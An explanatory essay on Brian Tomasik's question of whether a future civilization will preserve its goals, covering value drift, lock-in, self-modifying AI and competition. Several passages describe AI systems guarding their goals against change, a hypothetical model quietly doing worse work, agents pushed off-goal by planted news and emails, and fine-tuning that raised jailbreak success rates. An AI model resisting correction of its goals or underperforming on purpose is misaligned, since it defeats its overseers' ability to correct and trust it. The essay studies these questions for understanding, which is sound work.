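# Brian Tomasik on whether a future civilization will preserve its goals

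## The question, the essay and why Tomasik expects radical change

Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Brian Tomasik asks whether some future civilization will stop this change. Artificial intelligence matters here because people can copy software exactly, which they cannot do with a person, so a machine might keep one goal unaltered for a very long time. Tomasik finds the chances very unclear. He leans towards thinking the task is hard, though he allows that clever solutions may exist. Even if a civilization succeeds, he thinks values may change so much first that the ones it preserves would look almost completely alien to people alive today. The answer matters to anyone now trying to shape the values of the far future, because their work might have lasting, predictable effects or might mutate into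 something else within thousands or millions of years.

Tomasik writes about ethics, animal advocacy and the far future from a suffering-focused perspective, which prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. In his *Résumé* (2020), he describes himself as a cofounder of and adviser to the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank concerned with reducing suffering in the long run. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020. The essay is on Tomasik's own website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*, and is not one of the institute's publications.

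Michael Aird dates Tomasik's essay "2017/2020" in *Collection of work on value drift that isn't on the EA Forum*, presumably for the years of first publication and last revision. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long paper on whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, also gives 2020 in its citation. Tomasik quotes remarks that Robin Hanson and Ben Goertzel made in 2018, so he wrote at least part of the text after 2017. He made the essay's forecasts about machine minds before the general-purpose AI systems now in wide use existed.

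### What counts as preserving a goal

Goal preservation, in Tomasik's sense, means that an agent or civilization prevents its goals from drifting over time, except perhaps in ways it approves of under its current goals. Goal drift, or value drift, is change that it would not have approved of under its earlier goals. Someone who wants to avoid causing pain and learns that crabs feel it will approve of starting to care about crabs, but not of taking a pill that removes their concern about pain altogether. Other writers use "drift" more loosely. The *Value drift* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, counts growing wiser as a desirable kind of drift.

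The exception is harder to apply to a whole society. Suppose the founders of a state agree that a standing assembly may revise the moral code after long public argument, and two hundred years later the assembly permits something the founders would have found abhorrent. Tomasik's wording leaves unclear whether the founders must approve of the procedure or of the values it produces. Approval of the procedure seems the better reading, because an agent that already approved of the resulting values would more or less hold them already, and the exception would cover almost nothing. But if approving of any procedure were enough, founders who endorsed a lottery would "preserve" their goals whatever values it selected. So the founders also need a reason, based on their own goals, to trust the procedure.

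Value lock-in is different. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry briefly defines it as a state in which nobody can any longer alter the values that determine the long-term future. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it in terms of probabilities instead, because it is unclear what beings "can" alter if their makers designed them to dislike certain changes. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. The paper applies the term to conditions that last at least millions of years.

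Under this definition, the state with the assembly has goal preservation without lock-in, at least while nobody can predict where its debate will lead. After some centuries the assembly may reach a view so well tested that it will hardly ever change its mind, though it remains willing to listen. The definition then counts its values as locked in, just as it would those of a dictator who made his first guess permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that it cannot separate the two cases. Lock-in can also happen without anyone's goals surviving. Hanson, an economist who has long written about the far future, points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that decentralized competition might settle on whichever values are fittest, with no ruler imposing them. The result would be stable, but it need not resemble anything earlier agents wanted.

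A civilization can also keep its goals without stagnating. It could go on inventing things and settling other planets while pursuing the same aim. *AGI and Lock-in* treats a halt to philosophy, or to technological progress in general, as an extreme measure that a very conservative institution might take to shield its values from unfamiliar situations. A society's religion and manners can also gradually change while its technology stays the same.

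Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The definition doesn't specify what that agency decides, so a democratic world republic could qualify even if its citizens pursued quite different ends and voted in a new programme every few years. Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", if surveillance and similar technologies let it prevent internal challenges. In a multipolar world, where several independent powers compete, one agent could preserve its own goals perfectly and still lose all its influence.

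### Two questions and a third course

With these terms in hand, the essay's two questions come apart. One is whether any values will ever be preserved. The other is whether they will be the values of present-day humans. In symbols:

P(ours last) = P(some values last) × P(ours last, given that some do)

Tomasik gives no numbers. His "very unclear" refers to the first factor on the right, and he treats the second as very small. So even a reader who became convinced that preservation is technically easy, and raised the first factor close to one, could still think it very unlikely that anything we now care about will last.

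This leaves open a possibility between endless drift and an early lock-in of values like ours. Values may drift for a very long time and then become fixed, far from ours. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a reason to take this seriously: if a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one over a long enough period. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the probability of lock-in would be about 1 per cent within the next century and above 99.99 per cent within 100,000 years. Someone who accepted those numbers would expect values to become permanent eventually, after about ten thousand years of drift.

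The weak point is the assumption that the yearly chance is fixed. If it shrinks quickly enough, for example because power scatters across many star systems, the total chance may never come near certainty. Tomasik allows for something similar when he compares a civilization's goals to a golf ball rolling around a course. The ball may eventually drop into a hole and stay there, it may never reach one, or some outside force may knock it out again.

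### The case for radical change

Tomasik does not set his reasons out as a formal argument, but they run roughly as follows.

1. Values have changed greatly in the past, both over evolutionary time and within the last few centuries.
2. A trend that looks steady to those living through it may have no bearing on the distant future.
3. By default, then, we should expect our posthuman descendants to differ from us as much as we differ from the mammals of 50 million years ago, in their values as in everything else.
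4. It would be very surprising if 21st-century humans, out of all the forms of life there have been, were the ones whose values lasted.

Tomasik supports the first premise by observing that humans value quite different things from their fish ancestors. Medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern irreligion, gender equality and sexual freedom, and the early Christians would probably regard many liberal forms of Christianity as heresy. He quotes the AI researcher Goertzel as saying that people even fifty years ago would have thought a modern unbeliever hopelessly immoral.

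These changes clearly happened, but it is less certain how much of the change was drift in the defined sense. A peasant who hated unbelief because he thought it led to hell, and a descendant who is indifferent to it because he doesn't believe in hell, may share the same concern for other people's fate and disagree only about the facts. Tomasik himself notes that some core principles have been fairly stable across cultures, which he attributes partly to the similarity of human brains. The record also comes entirely from creatures that could not copy their minds or restore earlier versions of them, so it is good evidence about how values change without such ways to preserve them.

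Tomasik supports the second premise with a thought experiment. He imagines a small mammal, living 50 million years ago, that can read and do science. It studies tail length since the extinction of the dinosaurs, finds that tails keep getting longer, and concludes that they will do so indefinitely. (Tomasik says he has no idea whether tails really did get longer.) By the same reasoning, a 21st-century human sees that intentional cruelty has declined and moral concern has widened over a few centuries, and predicts a compassionate posthuman future. Tomasik suspects that both trends have essentially no relevance to the world of the year 1,000,000. He puts the burden of proof on those who claim that this time is different, and he links their confidence to the "end-of-history illusion", the habit of assuming that things will stay roughly as they are now.

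The thought experiment works well as a warning against extrapolation. The human in the story sees a trend but doesn't know what drives it, and so has little reason to expect it to continue for a million years. But one trait that came and went isn't enough to support the third premise, that values will change as much as everything else. Some traits last, such as nursing, which mammals did 50 million years ago and still do. Whether compassion will last like nursing or change like tail length depends on what sustains it, which the thought experiment doesn't address. People may well also try to keep their descendants' values from changing, which no mammal ever tried to do with the length of its descendants' tails.

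### The Copernican argument

Copernicus argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe, and under the principle named after him, people should not assume that they occupy a special position. Tomasik's "generalized Copernican principle" extends this to values. Life has existed on Earth for billions of years, and it would be very surprising if our values happened to survive for billions more.

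The principle bears on only one of the essay's two questions. If a million generations, including ours, have equal chances of being the one whose values last, our chance is one in a million. But the million chances add up to one, so in this example somebody's values are certain to last. A person can therefore accept the Copernican argument in full and still believe that lock-in is inevitable. The argument supports Tomasik's expectation that values will drift a great deal first.

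Even there its force depends on the comparison class. Fish and medieval peasants are no longer candidates, since other values have already replaced theirs, but they count as past failures. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, gives the next trial a 1 in n + 2 chance of success after n straight failures. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, or 12,000 generations of 25 years each, which makes our chance about 1 in 12,000. If we count only the three or so generations that have had electronic computers, the rule gives 1 in 5. Neither figure deserves much trust, since changing only the comparison class shifts the result by a factor of more than two thousand.

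Tomasik has made this complaint himself about arguments of the same kind, in another essay on his site, *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that we exist at a particular time and place, often by treating oneself as a random draw from a class of observers. He objects that the class is arbitrary, and that disputes can turn into "reference class tennis", with each side switching to whichever class suits it. In his view, people fall back on a broad class when they lack data. To guess how long your marriage will last, you might start with all marriages, then narrow to your own country, age group and education as the figures allow. In theory you should condition on everything you know.

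We know that our generation, or one soon after it, may build the first machines able to store goals exactly. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make such storage possible. If lock-in needs those machines, no earlier generation could have achieved it, so we can learn little from their failures. Being first would also give us an advantage. If the chance of lock-in is again about 1 per cent a century, starting when the machines appear, the first century has a 1 per cent chance of locking in its values. The hundredth has only about 0.37 per cent, because it gets a chance only if the previous ninety-nine have all failed. The first century is therefore more likely to succeed than any other single century, but it still has a 99 per cent chance of failing. How good our position is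 depends on the actual chance per century, which we can't work out from a Copernican argument. The machines might also store goals that their makers never meant to give them, in which case being first would not help preserve human values.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) rejects Derek Parfit's claim that we are, but he identifies two worldviews on which Parfit would be right, one of them based on the prospect of value lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by contrast, argues that values and institutions could be locked in this century, shaping civilization's course indefinitely.

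Tomasik also reads the principle as saying that people who believe they are special are usually wrong. If you think you are the smartest person alive, you are almost certainly mistaken, and perhaps the same is true of a generation that thinks its values will last forever. This reading describes a common human error and involves no random draw of observers, so his doubts about anthropic reasoning don't apply to it.

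The strength of this argument depends on where the belief comes from. Most people who think they are the smartest person alive probably believe it out of vanity. Someone who claims to be world chess champion can usually point to a match result, and is usually right. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which *AGI and Lock-in* cites among its examples of past instability, lasted twelve years, and those who were confident it would endure had no mechanism to make it do so. People who expect AI to lock in values permanently do propose a mechanism, the exact copying of minds and goals, but their belief is as well founded as the chess champion's only if that mechanism works.

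## Can a single agent or institution keep its goals?

Exact copying can preserve a goal only if some agent wants to use it that way and can. The motive seems easier to secure than the ability. In *The basic AI drives*, Stephen Omohundro (2008) imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who alters its utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes, so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would destroy the books it used to collect. That outcome is terrible by the agent's present standards, so it has a strong reason to stop the arsonist. Omohundro expects almost all advanced AI systems to protect their goals this way unless their designers counteract the tendency.

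Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this "goal-content integrity". He restricts it to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake, since any sensible agent will revise its subgoals as it learns. The argument has three premises:

1. The agent has final goals about the future.
2. It foresees that a change in those goals would change what it later does.
3. It can prevent the change at a cost worth paying.

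The argument also depends on the agent judging the future by its current goals, and critics have challenged this step. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational about means and ends. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she isn't failing to pursue any goal she has. One critic replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knowingly ensures that she won't get one.

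The critic seems right about Marian as most people would imagine her, but the exchange shows that much depends on the agent's design. Let V₀ be the agent's present scale of value, Vₜ its scale at time t, and sₜ the state of the world at that time. An agent that maximizes the sum of V₀(sₜ) will guard its goals. One that maximizes the sum of Vₜ(sₜ) would do best to give itself a goal that is trivial to satisfy. Southan concedes that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals, and says that the paper targets only the claim that instrumental rationality alone requires it.

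Bostrom himself lists cases in which an agent would change its own final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trade with it, or change its goals to satisfy someone else's wishes about what it should want. It might want to become more compassionate, for example. It might also delete a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify the storage it uses. The agent would approve of all these changes based on its current goals, so they count as goal preservation in Tomasik's sense.

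A motive may also be too weak to determine what an agent does. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he cares about other things too. He argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, are not strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. His argument is about catastrophic power-seeking, and he does not deny that agents would have some reason to protect their goals.

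His distinction still matters here, because an agent can have that reason and still accept risks to its goal. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and can repeatedly accept a 5 per cent risk of losing this goal in exchange for 10 per cent more output. Each bargain raises the expected number of paperclips (0.95 × 1.10 is about 1.05), so the agent should accept. After fifty such bargains, the chance that it still wants paperclips is about 8 per cent.

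### How tight the lock must be

Tomasik has a more abstract reason for thinking that goals may be preserved. He compares a stable state to a hole that a golf ball stays in once it falls in, and drift is not stable in this way.

A simple model shows what this argument needs. Suppose that a drifting civilization has a chance a of entering lock-in each century, and that a locked-in one has a chance b of leaving it. In the long run, the share of time it spends locked in is

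a / (a + b)

If, for illustration, the ball has a 1 per cent chance of entering the hole and a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving it, the share is about 91 per cent. If the two chances are equal, the share is 50 per cent, however small they are. So a high share requires the ball to be much less likely to leave the hole than to enter it, not just able to fall in.

A civilization that is locked in 91 per cent of the time could still change its values repeatedly. On these figures, a period of lock-in lasts 100,000 years on average, followed by about 10,000 years of drift. Over a million years the civilization would pass through roughly nine lock-ins, and the model doesn't require the values to be the same each time. For an even chance that one set of values lasts a million years, the risk of leaving lock-in must be below about 0.007 per cent a century. Tomasik's doubts about preservation are mostly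 reasons to think that no one could get the risk that low.

### Goals without a clear location

Tomasik thinks a single, unified agent may be able to preserve its goals if it has a precisely specified utility function. But he suspects that AGI may look more like a society of interacting parts with no overall goal stored anywhere, as in ecosystems, economies and even human brains. He quotes Hanson's observation that many different parts influence behaviour in larger systems, which makes it harder to isolate the ones that encode values. If such agents formed a world government, its aims would change with the make-up of the population.

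He also considers whether the government could avoid this by installing one utility function in every agent. Totalitarian states have tried something similar with people, with moderate but short-lived success. It would be easier with software, because the government could edit rebellious impulses out of an agent's code and watch for new ones with programs that need little computing power. But this assumes someone can find the impulses in the code, which is harder when a system has learned its goals from data than when a programmer wrote them.

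AI systems are easy to edit, so their goals and architecture could change radically in far less time than human brains take to evolve. Tomasik therefore expects AGI to speed up drift unless people make vigorous efforts to prevent it. Easy editing would also let them restore an old version, but only if they noticed the change and still wanted to reverse it.

### A billion self-modifications

An AI that improves itself might lose its goals by accident. Tomasik quotes a calculation by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Yudkowsky argues that an AI which doesn't prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong over a billion successive self-modifications, because each one carries its own chance of failure. If that chance is p and the failures are independent, the goal survives n changes with probability

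(1 − p)ⁿ

If a billion changes each carry an independent one-in-a-billion risk of altering an agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive them all is about 37 per cent. If the risk per change is one in a million, the chance is about 1 in 10⁴³⁴, which is effectively zero.

The result assumes that every change carries the same risk. If the first change has a 1 in 4 chance of corrupting the goal, the second 1 in 9, the third 1 in 16 and so on, the goal's chance of survival never falls below one half, even after infinitely many changes. But shrinking risks are not always enough. With risks of 1 in 2, 1 in 3, 1 in 4 and so on, the chance of surviving n changes is 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero. The goal has a positive chance of lasting forever only if the risks are all below one and add up to a finite total. An AI that grew better at checking itself with every improvement might meet this condition,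 but each improvement also makes the next version harder to check. The AI could also stop improving itself. If it stopped after a thousand changes, each with a one in a million risk, its goal would have a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving.

Proof helps because the risk of error need not grow with each change. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumptions shared by all the proofs are mistaken, and no other risk, the goal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving whether the AI makes one change or a billion. Yudkowsky claims only that an AI which proves its changes correct has some chance of working if its makers get everything else right.

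MIRI uses the term "Vingean reflection" for the problem of how a system can decide whether to trust a more intelligent successor. The system can't check the successor's decisions one by one, since if it could predict them all, it would already be as capable as the successor. It has to reason in general terms, for example that the successor will act only when it has proved the action safe. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. So a system cannot justify blanket trust in a successor that uses the same rules of proof. It can justify such trust if the successor's rules are weaker, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

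Machine-learning systems add a more basic problem, which is that nobody knows how to write down the statement a proof should establish. Their goals, so far as they have any, are implicit in billions of numbers adjusted during training. Proving that a network will go on "valuing compassion" would require a precise definition of compassion in terms of those numbers and the world the network will act on. Tomasik suspects that there may be a fundamental trade-off between how easy it is to prove things about a system and how freely the system can learn. Pressure from rivals to improve quickly would make the problem worse.

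Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, also doubts that the problem has a full solution. He doesn't expect fixed guardrails to hold, since a flexible system could work around them or persuade someone to remove them. He proposes giving the system a further goal about how its goals may change. One version relies on the contraction mapping theorem. If every round of revision brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeated revision settles on the same point wherever it starts. The system's goals would then become stable, but they would depend on the rule of revision and might be quite different from the ones it had at first.

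### Asking a human

To preserve human values in particular, people might require an AI to get a human's approval for any big action. Tomasik doubts that anyone could easily give an AI the precise motivation to keep a person around and consult her. He also doubts that she would understand the questions. Voters already struggle to judge which policies would achieve what they want, and she would have to judge the affairs of a galaxy-wide network of minds that think far faster and know far more than she does. She would have to rely on summaries, and whoever wrote them could steer her answers without changing her values.

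*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, offers a partial remedy. An institution could store the judge as software, either an emulated human brain or a specially designed AI, and restart it from the same saved state for every hard case. The judge would then never age or gradually change its mind, and nobody could wear down its values over time. To limit the influence of the summaries, the institution could start many copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. A copy of a human mind might still not understand the question.

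### The case that an institution could do it

Finnveden and colleagues begin with why past governments fell. Foreign powers overthrew some, as when the Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire when it was about a century old. Leaders died, and their successors wanted different things. New technologies helped new values spread, as printing did for Protestantism. Soldiers and officials joined rebellions or did nothing to stop them. A world government run by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies, no deaths in office and no human soldiers to change sides, and new technology would stop destabilising it once everything important had been invented.

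This shows that past failures are weak evidence about such a government, though some of their causes may matter less than they seem. Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

Storing the goal is the easy part of keeping it. Suppose that a stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. In a billion years, a single copy of a petabyte of data would accumulate about 30 million billion errors. If the institution keeps five copies and resets every bit to the majority value each day, the chance of a lasting error over the whole period falls to about 1 in 34,000. These figures are illustrative and assume that errors occur independently in each copy. A meteor would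 destroy all five copies if it hit a building that held them all, so the institution would need to keep them far apart.

But perfect storage doesn't protect against changes caused by learning. An AI that acts in the world has to take in new facts, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, some of those facts may alter them. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest often resetting AI systems to a state the institution has thoroughly tested. Where a job needs long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the AI doing it and veto anything catastrophic. If drift is effectively random, many copies with slightly different backgrounds could vote. If each of 21 copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them have is about 1 in 740,000.

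Voting does little against a flaw that all the copies share. If there is a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the risk stays at 1 per cent or more however many copies vote. For example, a civilization might lock in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and pain matter. One of its AI systems might then find an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. Suppose the new arrangement actually produces no pleasure, but a weakness in how all the civilization's minds reason keeps them from noticing the error. The supervisors and the freshly reset copies would approve the change, and the civilization would stop achieving its goal even though its stated goal stayed the same.

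A single agent or institution could use minds of very different designs so that they have fewer flaws in common, but it would need a way to check that they all had the same goal, and that check could also be faulty. It could instead forbid philosophical argument altogether, but someone would still have to recognize which arguments were dangerous, and new technology often raises philosophical questions.

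*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, at least at the start. Given that assumption, its authors are fairly confident. They think the arguments about storing information and fending off outsiders are solid. They are somewhat less certain about the argument for keeping AI systems faithful, because they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could be stable for millions of years, since it could stop changing altogether. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for even a trillion years.

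This conflicts less with Tomasik's view than it first appears to, because the paper is about whether a determined, dominant institution could keep its goals, while Tomasik is asking how likely it is that anyone will. A civilization might well choose not to keep its values if the only way to do so were to give up growth and inquiry.

### Drift in present-day AI systems

Researchers have begun to measure how well language-model agents keep to a goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage portfolios in a simulated stock market, with instructions to either maximize profits or minimize carbon emissions. They then used news stories and emails to press the agents toward the opposite goal, without ever ordering them to switch. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each agent's investments with those it made without this pressure. When the instructions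 simply stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agents to ignore every other aim greatly reduced drift. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the hardest setting, but all four drifted to some degree.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, using ten runs of 30 steps. The newer models didn't drift, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini, an older model that did drift, manage the portfolio for 30 steps before a newer model took over with access to the full record. Several of the newer models carried on in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

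The second experiment is directly relevant to the plan to reset AI systems. A fresh copy has to learn what has happened so far, and if it learns from the records of a predecessor that drifted, it may drift too. The first experiment is weaker evidence for lasting stability. An agent that drifted in a quarter of all runs would still complete ten runs without drifting about one time in eighteen, whereas Yudkowsky's calculation is about risks near one in a billion. The goals in both studies were also assigned in a prompt, and an agent may give up an assigned goal without any change in its deeper dispositions.

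Later agents do well on longer tasks. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), coding agents that built browser games over roughly a thousand model calls devoted 96 to 100 per cent of their work to what the user had asked for. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) studied something closer to self-improvement, in 54 runs where models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts. Three values, including honesty, appeared in most of each model's runs, and no model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. But these were stated values, and a model's behaviour can change while its stated values stay the same.

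Further training does change a model's behaviour. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers took models that already had safety training and trained them further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. The success rate of direct attempts to make the models break their safety rules rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 samples from the original safety training, the rate stayed at about 2 per cent. This illustrates Tomasik's point about easy editing on a small scale, since ordinary learning weakened the values and a little deliberate maintenance preserved them. A civilization might do such maintenance for as long as it wanted to. However, the researchers were outside the models and knew what to restore, while a civilization whose own values had drifted might not see anything to repair.

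Replacing one AI system with another could also introduce dispositions that nobody intended. Suppose a new model quietly does worse work on some kinds of task, though its predecessor never did, and its makers can't find the cause. An institution that passes its goals from one generation of AI to the next would need to find such changes before the new generation took over the checking.

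## What competition does to values when many agents hold power

An institution that solved all these internal problems might still have rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* sets this difficulty aside by assuming that one institution dominates. When many agents hold power, the values that govern the world can change even if each agent keeps its own. Suppose one group starts with 99 per cent of the world's wealth and increases its wealth by 2 per cent a year, while a second group, with different values, starts with 1 per cent and manages 3 per cent a year. On these made-up figures, the second group overtakes the first after about 470 years and holds more than 99 per cent of the wealth after a thousand.

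Robin Hanson expects competition to change the values of AIs. In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, he imagines AIs whose values are kept in small, modular parts, with spare copies and insulation from changes elsewhere in the system. Their values might drift much less internally than human values do, but Hanson thinks they "should still drift due to influence drift and competition", meaning that the mix of values in charge would change as some agents gained power and others lost it. He says people may someday coordinate to stop this, but doubts we are close.

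### Competition, cooperation and the age of spandrels

Darwinian competition requires only things that copy themselves, variation among the copies, and limited space and energy. The variants that copy themselves best come to predominate. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, follows this process from the first bacteria onwards and finds that cooperation also keeps recurring. Single cells joined to form bodies, ants formed colonies, and humans formed tribes, cities and nations. If the trend continued to its logical end, it would produce a world government. But people still compete inside states for money, votes and status, and, as Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, no state has ever ruled the whole world.

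Tomasik suggests that we live in an "age of spandrels". In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of evolution that selection did not favour for its own sake. Science, music and social norms now change the world far more than genes do, and mostly they don't help some people leave more descendants than others. Exceptions include Catholicism's ban on contraception and the Shakers' ban on procreation. Ideas also compete for attention, but they succeed by suiting human brains as they are. Random quirks in how people feel may therefore affect the future more now than at most times in the history of life.

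This complicates the historical argument that values will drift. If human values have changed so much in recent centuries under weak selection, ending competition would not be enough to stop them from changing. We also can't learn much from those centuries about what strong selection would do.

Assadi gives two reasons why strong selection might return. The first is that income per person can't grow forever on a fixed stock of resources, so population growth may eventually push people back towards subsistence, leaving them little to spare for values that don't help them compete. The second is that technology now changes too quickly for any practice to win out before conditions shift, but once invention slows, practices will have time to win out. Digital minds might evolve especially fast, because they could copy themselves easily and modify the copies to suit each job. Tomasik thinks concern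 for the powerless will probably fade if strong selection returns.

### Could machines freeze the distribution of influence?

The AI researcher Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, argues that machines might have the opposite effect and make influence much more stable. He starts from a model he calls naive, in which whoever controls the resources of one period controls what they produce in the next. He is interested in which values the resources serve, including self-interest, rather than which people hold them. Agents with patient values reinvest everything while impatient agents spend, so nearly all the wealth ends up serving patient values. After that, everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, so a group that controlled 1 per cent of the world's resources would keep that share for a very long time.

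The real world doesn't fit this model. Christiano thinks the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had only a small or unpredictable effect on the world today. He gives four reasons why it fails for humans, and argues that each may reverse once cheap machine intelligence has driven human wages below subsistence.

1. Parents can't determine their children's values. The owners or predecessors of a machine probably could, eventually, determine its values.
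2. Most income goes to workers. Someone with 1 per cent of the world's capital receives only about 0.3 per cent of its income. If machines do the work, someone who owns 1 per cent of the machines also collects 1 per cent of the income from labour.
3. Governments tax or confiscate very large fortunes. But machines may win political representation, and if 1 per cent of them share the owner's values, there is no particular reason to expect politics to make those values less common.
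4. Owners die, and the managers who take over never want exactly the same things. A machine could share its predecessor's values exactly and stay in the job indefinitely.

The point about wages is the strongest, since it follows almost directly from the assumption that machines replace human labour. The points about children and managers assume that someone can give a machine exactly the values they want and keep those values from changing, which Tomasik doubts. The political point depends on what rights machines obtain. Christiano called the conclusion "plausible though very far from certain". He also warned that influence might shift a great deal during the transition, perhaps to machines with alien values, before it became fixed.

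One of Tomasik's two replies is that investors do not all earn the same return, since some buy Google and others buy Pets.com. When a commenter on the original post raised the same objection, Christiano answered that the argument implies only that shares are "static in expectation", and that actual shares could vary considerably.

That leaves a lot of room. As an illustration, suppose that two value systems start with equal capital, and that in each round one of them, chosen by a coin toss, grows by 10 per cent. By symmetry, the expected share of each stays at 50 per cent. But after 400 rounds, a result one standard deviation from the average gives one side 20 more wins than the other, and its share is then

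1.1²⁰ / (1.1²⁰ + 1) ≈ 87 per cent

against 13 per cent for its rival. The leader should not expect to hold 87 per cent from then on, either. Another 20 net wins would raise its share only to 98 per cent, while 20 net losses would take it back to 50. If the game runs for another 400 rounds, its expected share falls to about 77 per cent.

Christiano's version fits better if large owners diversify their investments. Suppose that each new unit of wealth goes to one of two sides, with a probability equal to that side's current share. Each side's expected share then stays constant, and the actual shares gradually stabilize because each new unit is smaller relative to existing wealth. Index funds would move investors in this direction. But Tomasik notes that shares would still diverge unless everyone used them, and that some investments, such as those in very young companies, are hard to make through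 index funds. Other advantages, such as the influence people gain when a college friend becomes president, aren't investments and can't be bought through a fund.

His other reply is that the model only works if property rights and markets survive for a very long time. Almost every political institution that once looked robust has fallen, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. Christiano answered a similar point by saying that destroying half of all capitalists at random would leave each one's expected share unchanged. Tomasik objects that wars don't destroy at random. People with similar values tend to live near one another, and Germany's losses in the Second World War were partly due to the Third Reich's atrocious values. States may also unite against any state that seems about to dominate. Christiano agrees that the model would be disrupted if 10 per cent of people held some value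 and everyone else set out to eliminate it.

These upheavals weaken the argument more if people can foresee who will lose. If nobody can, the upheavals widen the range of outcomes, but a group's present share of power is still the best guide to its future share. A coalition against the strongest group is different because its target is predictable. More power now would probably still lead to more power later, but the increase would be less than proportional.

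Tomasik thinks such upheavals could disturb even a world of machines, because he doubts they would halt AI development. Companies might stop work during a revolution or a world war while armies carried on faster than before, and France and Russia both became great powers after their revolutions.

### When power moves and when values mutate

Tomasik ends his essay by distinguishing shifts in power among fixed values from changes in the values themselves, which limits how much his own objections prove. In the first case, which he calls distributional shift, each value's expected control over the far future is roughly proportional to the wealth and power behind it today, however unpredictable the course of events. The more troubling possibility is that the values themselves mutate through evolutionary pressure, mistakes in self-improvement or random change. If new values have replaced most of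 today's within a thousand years, it makes little sense to say that more power now means more power later.

A rough formula separates the two. Let S₀ be the share of power that a value has today, and m the chance per century that it mutates into something its present supporters would reject. If mutated values never change back and shares are otherwise static in expectation, the expected share after t centuries is

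S₀ × (1 − m)ᵗ

If m is zero, the expected share never changes, even if actual shares swing as much as in the coin-tossing game. If m is 1 per cent, again only for illustration, a value that starts with 10 per cent of all power has an expected share of about 9 per cent after a thousand years, 3.7 per cent after ten thousand and 0.0004 per cent after a hundred thousand. Anyone who campaigns for a value in the hope of affecting the far future is relying on m being very small.

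The formula treats mutation as all or nothing. If compassion later covered every human but no animals, however, some of its present supporters would see that as a total loss and others as a partial success.

Mutation also lets selection continue by steadily supplying new values. If every agent's values were fixed, competition could only select among existing values, and selection would end once the best competitor had won. So whether a single agent can keep its goals still matters when many agents compete.

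### Improving too fast to check

Competition may make agents more likely to lose their goals. Caspar Oesterheld argues this in *Self-improvement races*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog. An AI that accepts only changes to itself that it can prove safe has fewer to choose from than one that accepts any change that seems to work in tests, so the less careful AI can improve faster.

Oesterheld supports this with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as pursuing a certain goal. The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs.

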